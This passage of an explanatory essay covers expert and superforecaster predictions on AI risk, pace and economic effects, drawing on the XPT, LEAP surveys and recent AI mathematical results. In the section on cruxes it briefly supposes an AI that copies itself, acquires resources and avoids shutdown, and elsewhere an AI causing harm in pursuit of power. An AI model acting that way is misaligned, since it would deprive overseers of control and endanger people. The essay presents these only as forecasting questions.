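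Karger and colleagues think the result makes more sense if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, which is easier to do when nobody will be able to prove them wrong. They agree that it would be puzzling if participants had instead been methodically weighing faint clues about the distant future. In support of their explanation, they report that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, when they could be proved wrong.

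That pattern also has an innocent explanation. Someone might sincerely expect AI to remain harmless until it is far more capable than people, and so give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. A superforecaster who gives AI a tiny chance of causing extinction by 2100 is also as safe from correction as an expert who gives it a large one.

In comments on the institute's announcement, several participants blamed the format. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time they had forgotten the details. This person described their teammates as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames whose notes looked hastily written. Another had never seen a comment thread change anyone's mind on a subject this complicated, and had wanted to set up calls. The dropout rate was also 51% among experts, compared with 19%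 among superforecasters, so some superforecasters may have had few experts left to argue with.

### The follow-up with 22 people

If superforecasters and experts disagreed because their discussions were poor, better discussions should have narrowed the gap. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned group were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts.

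The two groups read background material, wrote to each other and met on video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They forecast the likelihood of an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, keeps the population below a million or the world economy at a tiny fraction of its present size.

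The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The sceptics' arguments had little to do with the concerned group's fall. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

The organisers chose these people because they disagreed so strongly, so 20% and 0.12% do not represent experts and superforecasters in general. But the study is good evidence that misunderstanding was not the main obstacle to agreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. One could object that 31 hours is too little for a subject like this, but Karger replies that nothing suggests people would have agreed after 1,000.

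### Looking for a question that would change minds

Participants spent much of the eight weeks searching for "cruxes", events that would be visible by 2030 and would change people's estimates for 2100. If the two sides disagreed about 2100 because they expected different things by 2030, they could wait until 2030 to see who was right.

A crux can't be expected to move a consistent forecaster in a known direction, because today's estimate already allows for both possible answers. If p is the probability that the event happens, then

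estimate now = p × (estimate if it happens) + (1 − p) × (estimate if it doesn't).

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. According to Karger, the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance and would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. These figures imply that they would lower it only to about 0.09% if it didn't, so a typical sceptic was 99% sure that their estimate would barely change. The concerned group would become less worried if several more years of progress produced no such finding.

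The institute calculated that the answer to this question would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical concerned participant and a typical sceptic from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

Individual effects were sometimes larger. For at least half of each group, at least one question was 5% to 10% as informative as being told whether AI would cause the catastrophe. In the institute's example, a concerned participant starts at 25%, and an event with a 20% chance of happening would lower that estimate to 6.2% if it happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. The most informative questions for one group were rarely the most informative for the other. The concerned group's estimates depended most on progress in making AI systems pursue the right goals, and the sceptics' on whether lethal new technologies appeared or an AI caused real harm in pursuit of power. Near-term effects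 on the economy, which often come up in public debate, mattered little to either group.

These results cover one question at a time. Several surprises together might change people's estimates much more, but the institute can't say how much because it didn't measure how the questions were related. It also invited readers to propose better questions.

One of the more informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Giving weight to this can be sensible, since a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests that something important has happened. But it also means that members of each group are partly waiting for one another, so their judgements are not fully independent.

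### Agreement about the next thousand years

The two groups were much closer on some long-range questions. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

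The institute also asked about a set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the population because an AI had the wrong goals, and very low human well-being caused by AI. The concerned group put the chance of at least one of these outcomes at 40%, and the sceptics at 30%. Karger concludes that much of the disagreement is about timing.

This is probably right in part, and it fits the XPT, where the relative gap between superforecasters and AI experts narrowed from 200-fold for 2030 to eightfold for 2100. But the thousand-year question both allowed more time and counted outcomes that the question about 2100 left out, such as billions of people living miserably. It is unclear from the figures how much of the rise in the sceptics' estimate, from 0.12% to 30%, came from each change. A reader who commented on the institute's summary broadly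 agreed with the concerned group but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than some kind of extremely bad outcome. A definition limited to extinction and collapse leaves out most of what such people fear.

Some of the sceptics objected to the label. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought the policy should be the same whether the chance of losing most of humanity was 1% or 25%. People who share this second view can work together without agreeing on the probability, though they might still disagree about how much to give up for safety in the next ten years.

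The institute found that the two groups' estimates rested on different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, so a rapid end of humanity would be very strange. The concerned group began from the history of species, in which the arrival of humans led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. They were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, while the sceptics wanted observed evidence. Both starting points are reasonable, and events before 2030 are unlikely to show which suits AI better.

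### How far the comparison can be trusted

Few AI experts took part in the XPT, and very few answered some of the questions. Hadshar gives an example in a companion summary about when advanced AI will arrive. During the tournament, five AI experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. Their median was 25%, against 2.75% for superforecasters, and Karger cites this as one of the strongest disagreements outside the risk questions. After the tournament, the organisers put the same question to 23 AI experts, whose median was 5%. The superforecasters' answer hardly changed, at 3%, so most of the earlier disagreement came from having asked only five experts.

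The extinction figures are more robust. The 21 AI experts who also answered the later survey had given a median of 2% in the tournament, compared with 0.225% for the superforecasters who answered both. Both medians are lower than those of the full groups, but the experts' median was still about nine times as high as the superforecasters'.

Critics more often object to how participants were recruited. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meet-up. The discussion *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* suggests this could have shifted the experts' opinions as a group. The dropout rate may have made the problem worse, if the experts who stayed for months of unusual work were also more open than most to unconventional ideas.

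Two comparisons suggest that recruitment isn't the whole explanation. The thousands of AI authors in the AI Impacts surveys, who weren't chosen for their ties to the movement, gave a median of 5% in 2023, even when the question was limited to the next hundred years. That is higher than the 3% in the XPT, although the AI Impacts question was broader. The XPT's nuclear experts also gave a higher estimate for nuclear war than the movement's best-known ones. They put the chance of extinction alone at 0.55% by 2100, while Toby Ord, a philosopher prominent in effective altruism, puts the chance of any existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 0.1% by 2120.

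Superforecasters' record also covers only short-range questions, though no other group has a long-range record. They earned the title mostly on questions about elections, prices or protests, where similar events have happened many times. Assuming that things will stay much the same works well on such questions, but it would produce very inaccurate forecasts if AI does break with the past.

One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement listed other forecasters who had done especially well in recent public contests, including the Samotsvety team and the combined forecast on Metaculus, and noted that both rate the danger from AI higher than the average XPT superforecaster does. The list is short, and the commenter admitted that it might be selective. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found no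 correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk, so the tournament's early results don't favour either side.

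## Do experts and forecasters agree on the pace and scale of AI progress?

In the XPT, superforecasters thought AI much less likely to cause human extinction than AI experts did, but the two groups were fairly close on when AGI would arrive. LEAP has since asked a larger panel of experts and superforecasters dozens of questions about how fast AI will improve and how large its effects will be. The two groups mostly give similar answers, but individuals within each group often disagree.

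### Similar groups

LEAP's first three survey waves, all in 2025, produced 68 forecasts whose answers can be clearly ranked by how much AI progress they imply. Murphy and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between experts and superforecasters on 69% of these. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts on 26% and more on 4%. In a randomly chosen pair of one expert and one superforecaster, the expert would expect faster progress about 55% of the time, excluding ties.

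The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a fourth wave, from November and December 2025, that showed the same pattern. The first two rows of the table come from the earlier waves and the last two from the fourth.

| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | US public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless vehicles, 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
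| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that come from drugs discovered with AI, 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
| World capacity of very large data centres, end of 2030 | 92 GW | 86 GW | 83 GW |
| Year by which three companies with five or fewer staff are each worth $10 billion | 2032 | 2033 | 2031 |

A test that finds no significant difference doesn't prove that two groups agree. With only about 60 superforecasters, LEAP could miss a moderate gap, though it easily detected the one on driverless vehicles.

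Murphy and colleagues also compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts. They compared each of the six pairs of groups on 68 forecasts and found significant differences in 32 of the 408 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about 20, and the few extra differences mean little because many of the comparisons concern the same question at different dates. The result counts against the popular idea that economists doubt AI progress while company employees believe in it, but the groups are small, and industry staff were the least willing to join the panel.

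### Divided members

Members of these groups disagreed widely. A quarter of experts gave a median forecast of 50% or more for the share of sales from drugs discovered with AI, and another quarter gave 10% or less. One panellist wrote of a "wide consensus on the rapid evolution of AI", while another called the survey's scenario of rapid progress "unhinged".

Murphy and colleagues measured how much of the variation in forecasts comes from such disagreement and how much from each expert's own uncertainty. On many questions, panellists gave three numbers: a middle forecast, a low one with a 25% chance that the truth would fall below it, and a high one with a 25% chance that the truth would exceed it. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three numbers, much as AI Impacts does with dates, and combined the curves into one. It then divided the variance of the combined curve, a standard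 measure of spread, using a rule called the law of total variance:

total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means.

The first term measures each forecaster's own uncertainty, and the second measures disagreement between forecasters. Suppose two experts forecast the share of US work hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030. One expects 15% and the other 35%, each with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Each forecast has a variance of 10² = 100, so the average variance is 100. The two means are each 10 points from their midpoint of 25%, so the variance of the means is also 100. The total is 200, half from uncertainty and half from disagreement. If both experts settled on 25% with their uncertainty unchanged, the disagreement would disappear and the total would fall to 100.

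Across all the questions that allowed this calculation, disagreement between experts made up 51% of the variation and individual uncertainty 49%. The split varies with the question and the date. For work hours, uncertainty made up 65% of the variation in forecasts for 2025 and 53% for 2030, so disagreement had a larger share at the later date. The exact shares also depend on the shape of the fitted curves, because panellists gave only the probability of outcomes beyond their low and high forecasts.

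Groups can agree on average while their members disagree, because each group may contain the same range of opinion. If one economist says 15% and another 35%, and two computer scientists say the same, both professions average 25%. Knowing a person's profession then doesn't help predict their forecast. LEAP's panel is close to this pattern. For a minister seeking advice on the pace of AI, the choice of individual expert therefore matters much more than the choice between economists and computer scientists.

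People can also make the same forecast for different reasons. In the fourth wave, some panellists attributed high company valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise companies' revenues without the need for more staff. The two groups would react very differently to the same news.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

One of LEAP's first questions described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario AI is a capable assistant, in the "moderate" one it is an effective collaborator, and in the "rapid" one it matches or surpasses the best people in most fields. The survey asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the world they saw. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one, but the first version of Murphy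 and colleagues' report described these figures as the chances of each scenario happening.

Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out the difference between forecasting a share and forecasting a probability in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025). Forecasting that a candidate will win 55% of the vote isn't the same as giving the candidate a 55% chance of winning. Someone who thinks a volcano has a 51% chance of erupting by 2050 should expect either nearly all volcanologists or nearly none to report an eruption that year, rather than 51% of them.

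In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, forum user titotal showed that the survey's report had mixed up three questions. A forecaster who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, for example, can give a different answer to each.

| Question | What the forecaster also assumes | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will progress be rapid? | Nothing | 23% |
| Will the panel's most common choice be "rapid"? | A 90% chance if progress is rapid, 20% if it isn't | 36% |
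| What share of panellists will choose "rapid"? | 85% if progress is rapid, 20% if it isn't | 35% |

The second answer is 23% × 90% + 77% × 20%, and the third is 23% × 85% + 77% × 20%. LEAP scores answers to the third question by squared error, so the best answer is the expected share. That share is also the chance that a panellist picked at random in 2030 will choose "rapid". It equals the chance of rapid progress only if the forecaster expects every panellist to judge correctly.

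Few people would do this arithmetic in the middle of a survey. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Nobody can tell how many panellists answered the question as written and how many gave the probability of rapid progress instead.

The institute corrected the report by early December 2025. It now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the project, record the same change there. The institute defended the question itself, arguing that a direct question would be impossible to score because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes. It also argued that the panel's collective judgement deserves more trust than any one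 member's. titotal accepted that a survey needs some questions it can score but wanted LEAP to ask for the plain probability as well. titotal also agreed that the mistake did not undermine the rest of the report.

Bouchard also objected that the scenarios gave no option to someone who expected AI to stall. Even the "slow" one has AI doing about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots loading dishwashers in some homes. Calling this much progress "slow" may have led people to raise their forecasts. One of the report's authors replied that respondents only had to choose the best match, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. If panellists disagree that much about what AI can do today, they will also disagree about what counts as slow.

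A later study by the institute, on AI and the economy, used nearly the same scenarios but asked directly how likely each one was. Economists gave the rapid scenario 14% on average, compared with 23% in LEAP. The lower figure would fit with the idea that asking about votes inflates small probabilities, but different people answered the two surveys, so the comparison can't show how much the wording mattered.

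### The scale of AI's impact by 2040

LEAP repeats some questions to see how opinions change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. That wave repeated a question about AI's effect on society by 2040, measured on the "technological Richter scale", which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank inventions by importance. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("technology of the century"), agriculture at level 9 ("technology of the millennium") and the rise of humans at level 10.

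| Average probability for AI in 2040 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Level 8 | 35% | 34% |
| Level 9 | 24% | 23% |
| Level 10 | 11% | 8.5% |

Experts as a group gave a 70% chance that AI would matter at least as much as electricity, up from 63% in mid-2025. Some of that rise could come from differences in who replied, so the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times provide better evidence. The experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups roughly halved in nine months. The public's forecast barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

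Some panellists changed their forecasts substantially, in both directions, which these averages don't show. Over the nine months between the two waves, 15% raised their forecast of how much AI would matter by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one level, in response to the same news.

In 2025, superforecasters tended to expect slower progress than experts did, but they later expected faster progress on one measure. That measure is METR's estimate of the longest software tasks AI systems can complete with at least 80% success, where length is the time a human expert would need. The median superforecaster expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. For the end of 2026, all three groups expected between three and four hours.

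The groups also differed on whether AI's effects would be good. Seventy percent of superforecasters thought AI would have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public. Experts were more likely than superforecasters to think AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships (68% compared with 51%).

### When most of the panel would call it AGI

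The eighth wave also included a question about AGI, defined as a commercially available AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming that it would arrive by then, the experts gave a median date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters gave a median date of 2047.

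The year 2050 is easy to misquote because it is conditional on AGI arriving this century, so it leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't. Multiplying each conditional probability by 80% accounts for that chance.

| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| About 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

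The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (50% ÷ 80%). That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the date is around 2057 if the probability rises steadily between those years.

This is an approximation, because the median of one question multiplied by the median of another may not equal the median of each person's two answers multiplied together. Suppose three experts give AGI a 40%, 80% and 95% chance of arriving before 2100, and a 50%, 30% and 80% chance of arriving by 2050 if it comes at all. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's two answers gives 20%, 24% and 76%, with a median of 24%. The institute could find the true figure by multiplying each person's answers first and then taking the median.

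LEAP's implied date for AGI is later than 2042, the date AI researchers gave for HLMI in the 2024 AI Impacts survey, even though LEAP's AGI needs no physical skills and can cost more than a person. It is much earlier than 2098, the date they gave for full automation of labour. A date between the two is perhaps unsurprising, because LEAP's definition refers to both tasks and occupations, and the AI Impacts surveys got very different dates when they asked about one or the other. LEAP and the AI Impacts surveys also had different respondents.

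The AGI question also repeats part of the design that Bouchard and titotal criticised. Strictly, it asks for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year in which that happens. Unlike the question about the three scenarios, it asks for a real probability, but of a majority verdict rather than of AGI itself. The panel's date will be later than the date when AI meets the two conditions if experts are slow to accept that a system qualifies, and it could be earlier if many of them are easily impressed. The institute announced LEAP as a three-year project, so unless it extends the panel, there will be no panellists to vote in 2030 or 2057.

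### What company leaders predict

Murphy and colleagues compared the panel's forecasts with public statements by the heads of leading AI companies.

| Speaker | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AGI probably during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029 |
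| Elon Musk, xAI | December 2024 | AI almost certain to exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | August 2025 | Something one could reasonably call AGI in five to ten years, possibly nearer five |

The report summarizes these predictions as human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, which doesn't fit Hassabis's range of 2030 to 2035. Even he expected AGI well before most of the panel did. The panel's answers in 2026 imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

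None of the leaders defined their terms as precisely as LEAP does, so part of the gap could come from differing definitions. Job forecasts are easier to compare. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The median LEAP expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, less than the 6.8% that recent trends would suggest. Amodei was describing what could happen, while the panel's figure is a median estimate, so the two forecasts don't directly contradict each other.

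Company leaders may expect faster progress because they know about systems that outsiders haven't seen. If that were the main reason, company employees on the panel should also have expected faster progress than academics, and as a group they didn't. But only 20 of the 76 industry panellists worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and some left questions blank because they had inside information. The people with the most relevant private knowledge may therefore be missing from the answers that knowledge would have affected.

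### What fast progress would do to the economy

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, separated beliefs about AI's abilities from beliefs about the effects of those abilities. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Each person estimated the probability of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, then forecast the US economy overall and under each scenario.

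The groups again agreed about the pace of AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), economists gave moderate or rapid progress a combined probability of 61%, AI experts 62%, superforecasters 55% and the public 59%. The median respondent in every group expected the economy to grow by 2.5% a year, above the 1.7% to 2% in typical official and private forecasts.

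Economists' forecasts changed more when they assumed rapid progress:

| US economy in 2050 | Economists' overall forecast | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Annual growth | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Size of the economy | $43.7 trillion | $54.7 trillion |
| Share of adults working or looking for work | 58% | 55% |

In 2025, 62.6% of adults were working or looking for work. Economists attributed about half of the forecast fall to 55%, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. In the rapid scenario, they also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of the country's wealth, as they last did in 1939. These would be large changes, but each has happened before in the United States. They also fall far short of the explosive growth that some theorists expect from AI that can do nearly all work.

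The economists gave several reasons for expecting so little growth from such capable AI. Earlier inventions such as electricity took decades to raise productivity, power stations and data centres take years to build, and an ageing population slows growth. They were also very unsure. Their typical range for growth in the rapid scenario was 1% to 7% a year, and it was meant to have an 80% chance of including the true figure.

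Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about the economy in the long run came mainly from their beliefs about what highly capable AI would do, and less from their beliefs about how soon it would exist. An expert's overall forecast depends on both how likely they think each scenario is and what they expect to happen in it. Suppose an economist gives rapid progress a 10% chance and expects growth of 3.5% if it happens and 2.3% otherwise. Their overall forecast is 2.4%. Raising the chance of rapid progress to 30% increases the forecast to 2.7%. Keeping the chance at 10% but expecting 7% growth in the rapid scenario increases it to almost 2.8%.

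In LEAP's tenth wave, run from 16 June to 7 July 2026, the median expert forecast higher growth, expecting advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, with a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the results. The two growth figures don't conflict directly, because the LEAP panel includes many non-economists and its question covered more countries. The same experts expected rapid progress to raise American life expectancy to 95 by 2100, compared with 85 if progress is slow, but to have almost no effect on life satisfaction worldwide.

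### Agreement on pace and disagreement on danger

In a 2025 pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts in forecasting AI and 10 superforecasters whether AI systems that do AI research would greatly accelerate progress. The study found the same division between speed and effects, this time for disasters.

The study measured progress in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in developers' methods. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and better methods halve the power needed for a given result, effective compute has grown fourfold. Participants estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be at least three times the earlier pace. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the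 median superforecaster 8%.

Participants then answered again, assuming that tests had shown AI outperforming human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The medians became 20.5% and 18%, and nearly all of the change was in the superforecasters' median. Both groups would have learned little from AI beating people at day-long research tasks, since many participants already expected that by 2027.

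The two groups disagreed sharply about how faster AI progress would affect the world. The study asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of the world's energy use within a year and a disaster on the scale of Covid-19. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming that progress had become three or even ten times faster raised both groups' estimates but did not close the gap. The experts mostly took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would transform energy use. Superforecasters disagreed about whether it meant AGI, and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes.

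With so few participants, one or two different people could have changed these medians substantially, and METR calls the results only suggestive. The experts were also unusual in that all had some experience forecasting AI trends and only one had a doctorate in computer science. But a gap of at least 36-fold is hard to explain by the choice of participants alone, and it resembles the XPT's result for extinction.

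LEAP's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, came closest to asking about the worst outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years:

| By | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
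| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

AI experts in the XPT had put the probability of the same kind of catastrophe at 12% by 2100, without assuming any particular speed of progress. The LEAP figures the institute highlights come from experts, so they don't show whether superforecasters still give much lower estimates. Superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than experts about a far smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. They put its probability at 70%, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public.

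None of these studies reports a forecast of human extinction. A catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity would leave more than seven billion people alive. The worst disasters covered in the METR pilot were on the scale of a pandemic, and in the economists' study existential risk came up only in respondents' explanations of their answers. In the XPT, superforecasters and AI experts had differed mainly over how dangerous AGI would be once it existed, so agreement about the pace of AI doesn't imply agreement about extinction.

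## Does the forecasting record show whose long-term judgement to trust?

The forecasting record does not yet show whose long-term judgement to trust. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had known answers, and superforecasters and domain experts had done about equally well on them. Experts did better on the AI questions, but the most accurate participants were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the least accurate. Since then, AI has reached several milestones much sooner than most forecasters expected. This is evidence about when AGI might arrive, but weaker evidence about how dangerous it would be.

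### How to score a forecast

Tournaments that score probabilities need a proper scoring rule, meaning one under which people get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. The best-known is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is

(forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and answering 50% always scores 0.25.

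If Gita thinks an event has a 10% chance and reports 10%, her expected score is 10% × 0.81 + 90% × 0.01 = 0.09. Reporting 0% would worsen it to 0.10 and reporting 30% would worsen it to 0.13, so she has no reason to feign certainty or to exaggerate.

*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that superforecasters averaged 0.081 on one large set of questions and the language model GPT-4.5 averaged 0.101. Averages from different sets of questions aren't comparable, because everyone gets low scores on easy questions.

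In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. Superforecasters in the XPT had given this a 2.3% chance, which scores (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95. The experts' 8.6% scores 0.84. Both scores are very bad, though the experts' is slightly better.

### What the XPT's first results showed

The table gives the probabilities from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* for four AI results, with Brier scores that treat each result as a yes-or-no question.

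| AI result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' Brier score | Experts' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.95 | 0.84 |
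| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 0.82 | 0.58 |

Experts did better on all four, but these aren't independent tests of judgement. Language models improved faster than people expected, and anyone who didn't foresee that would probably have been wrong on every row.

Superforecasters were more accurate than experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected more technological change than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but this made their forecasts more accurate only for AI.

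Across all 38 questions, the most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have been around the 3rd percentile of participants.

However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. This seriously limits what the results can show about catastrophes, because a formula that always predicts "no disaster" gets a perfect score every year until one happens.

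Forecasters also underestimated AI progress in an earlier contest. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had professional superforecasters predict scores on AI benchmarks, including MATH. A year later the best score on MATH was 50.3%, which they had considered very unlikely. Accounts differ on whether knowing about AI made forecasts more accurate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated, and that the superforecasters were furthest off. Both could be right, since one well-informed researcher can do better than superforecasters even if a typical researcher does worse.

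### The Millennium Prize Problems

Mathematics gives the clearest test of more recent forecasts, because a proof is either right or wrong. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems, and before 2026 mathematicians had solved only one. Several groups of forecasters had predicted when AI would solve another, but under different conditions.

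In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked when AI, given a list of long-standing unsolved problems, could "solve one without more input from humans". They counted a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it in less than a year if it chose to. The combined forecast for an even chance was later than 2047, the survey's date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

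It took less than three years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that an internal system had proved that the equations describing how fluids flow can break down in finite time. OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the company had started the system on all six open Millennium Prize problems a week earlier. Up to 10,000 copies, or "agents", worked at once and found the proof in about 88 hours. The researcher Noam Brown said of the six problems, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

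Giving an AI the whole list is almost exactly what the survey described, but it is less clear whether the condition about human input was met. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, OpenAI's researchers passed key ideas between teams of agents, and one researcher compared their role to a bumblebee "cross-pollinating across different groups". On a strict reading, that is more input from humans, even if the agents had produced all the ideas themselves.

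There is also a dispute about the training data. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent nearly a year on closely related problems and used OpenAI's tools for some of the work. OpenAI says its researchers and agents did not see this work before it became public, but that it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

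Even so, AI has probably reached the milestone as the survey defined it. The survey asked what a laboratory could do within a year, and software could plausibly carry ideas from one team of agents to another. If AI has reached the milestone, the forecast was more than 20 years too late.

In November, Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers and the most famous problem on the list. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean long, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). The result clearly fails the condition about human input, because Alpöge says he guided the work towards the right approach before Claude "far outpaced" him, in a letter quoted by the blogger Zvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

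| Forecast | Condition | Met by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023: even chance some time after 2047 | Feasible "without more input from humans" | Probably |
| Metaculus question opened in 2024: median of December 2035 | AI "operating independently", with the proof in a peer-reviewed journal | No, on a strict reading, because people helped |
| LEAP, 2025: 60% by 2040 | AI solves a problem or substantially helps to | Yes |
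| Superforecasters, 2026: 10% by the end of the year | Someone solves another Millennium problem after Navier–Stokes | Yes |

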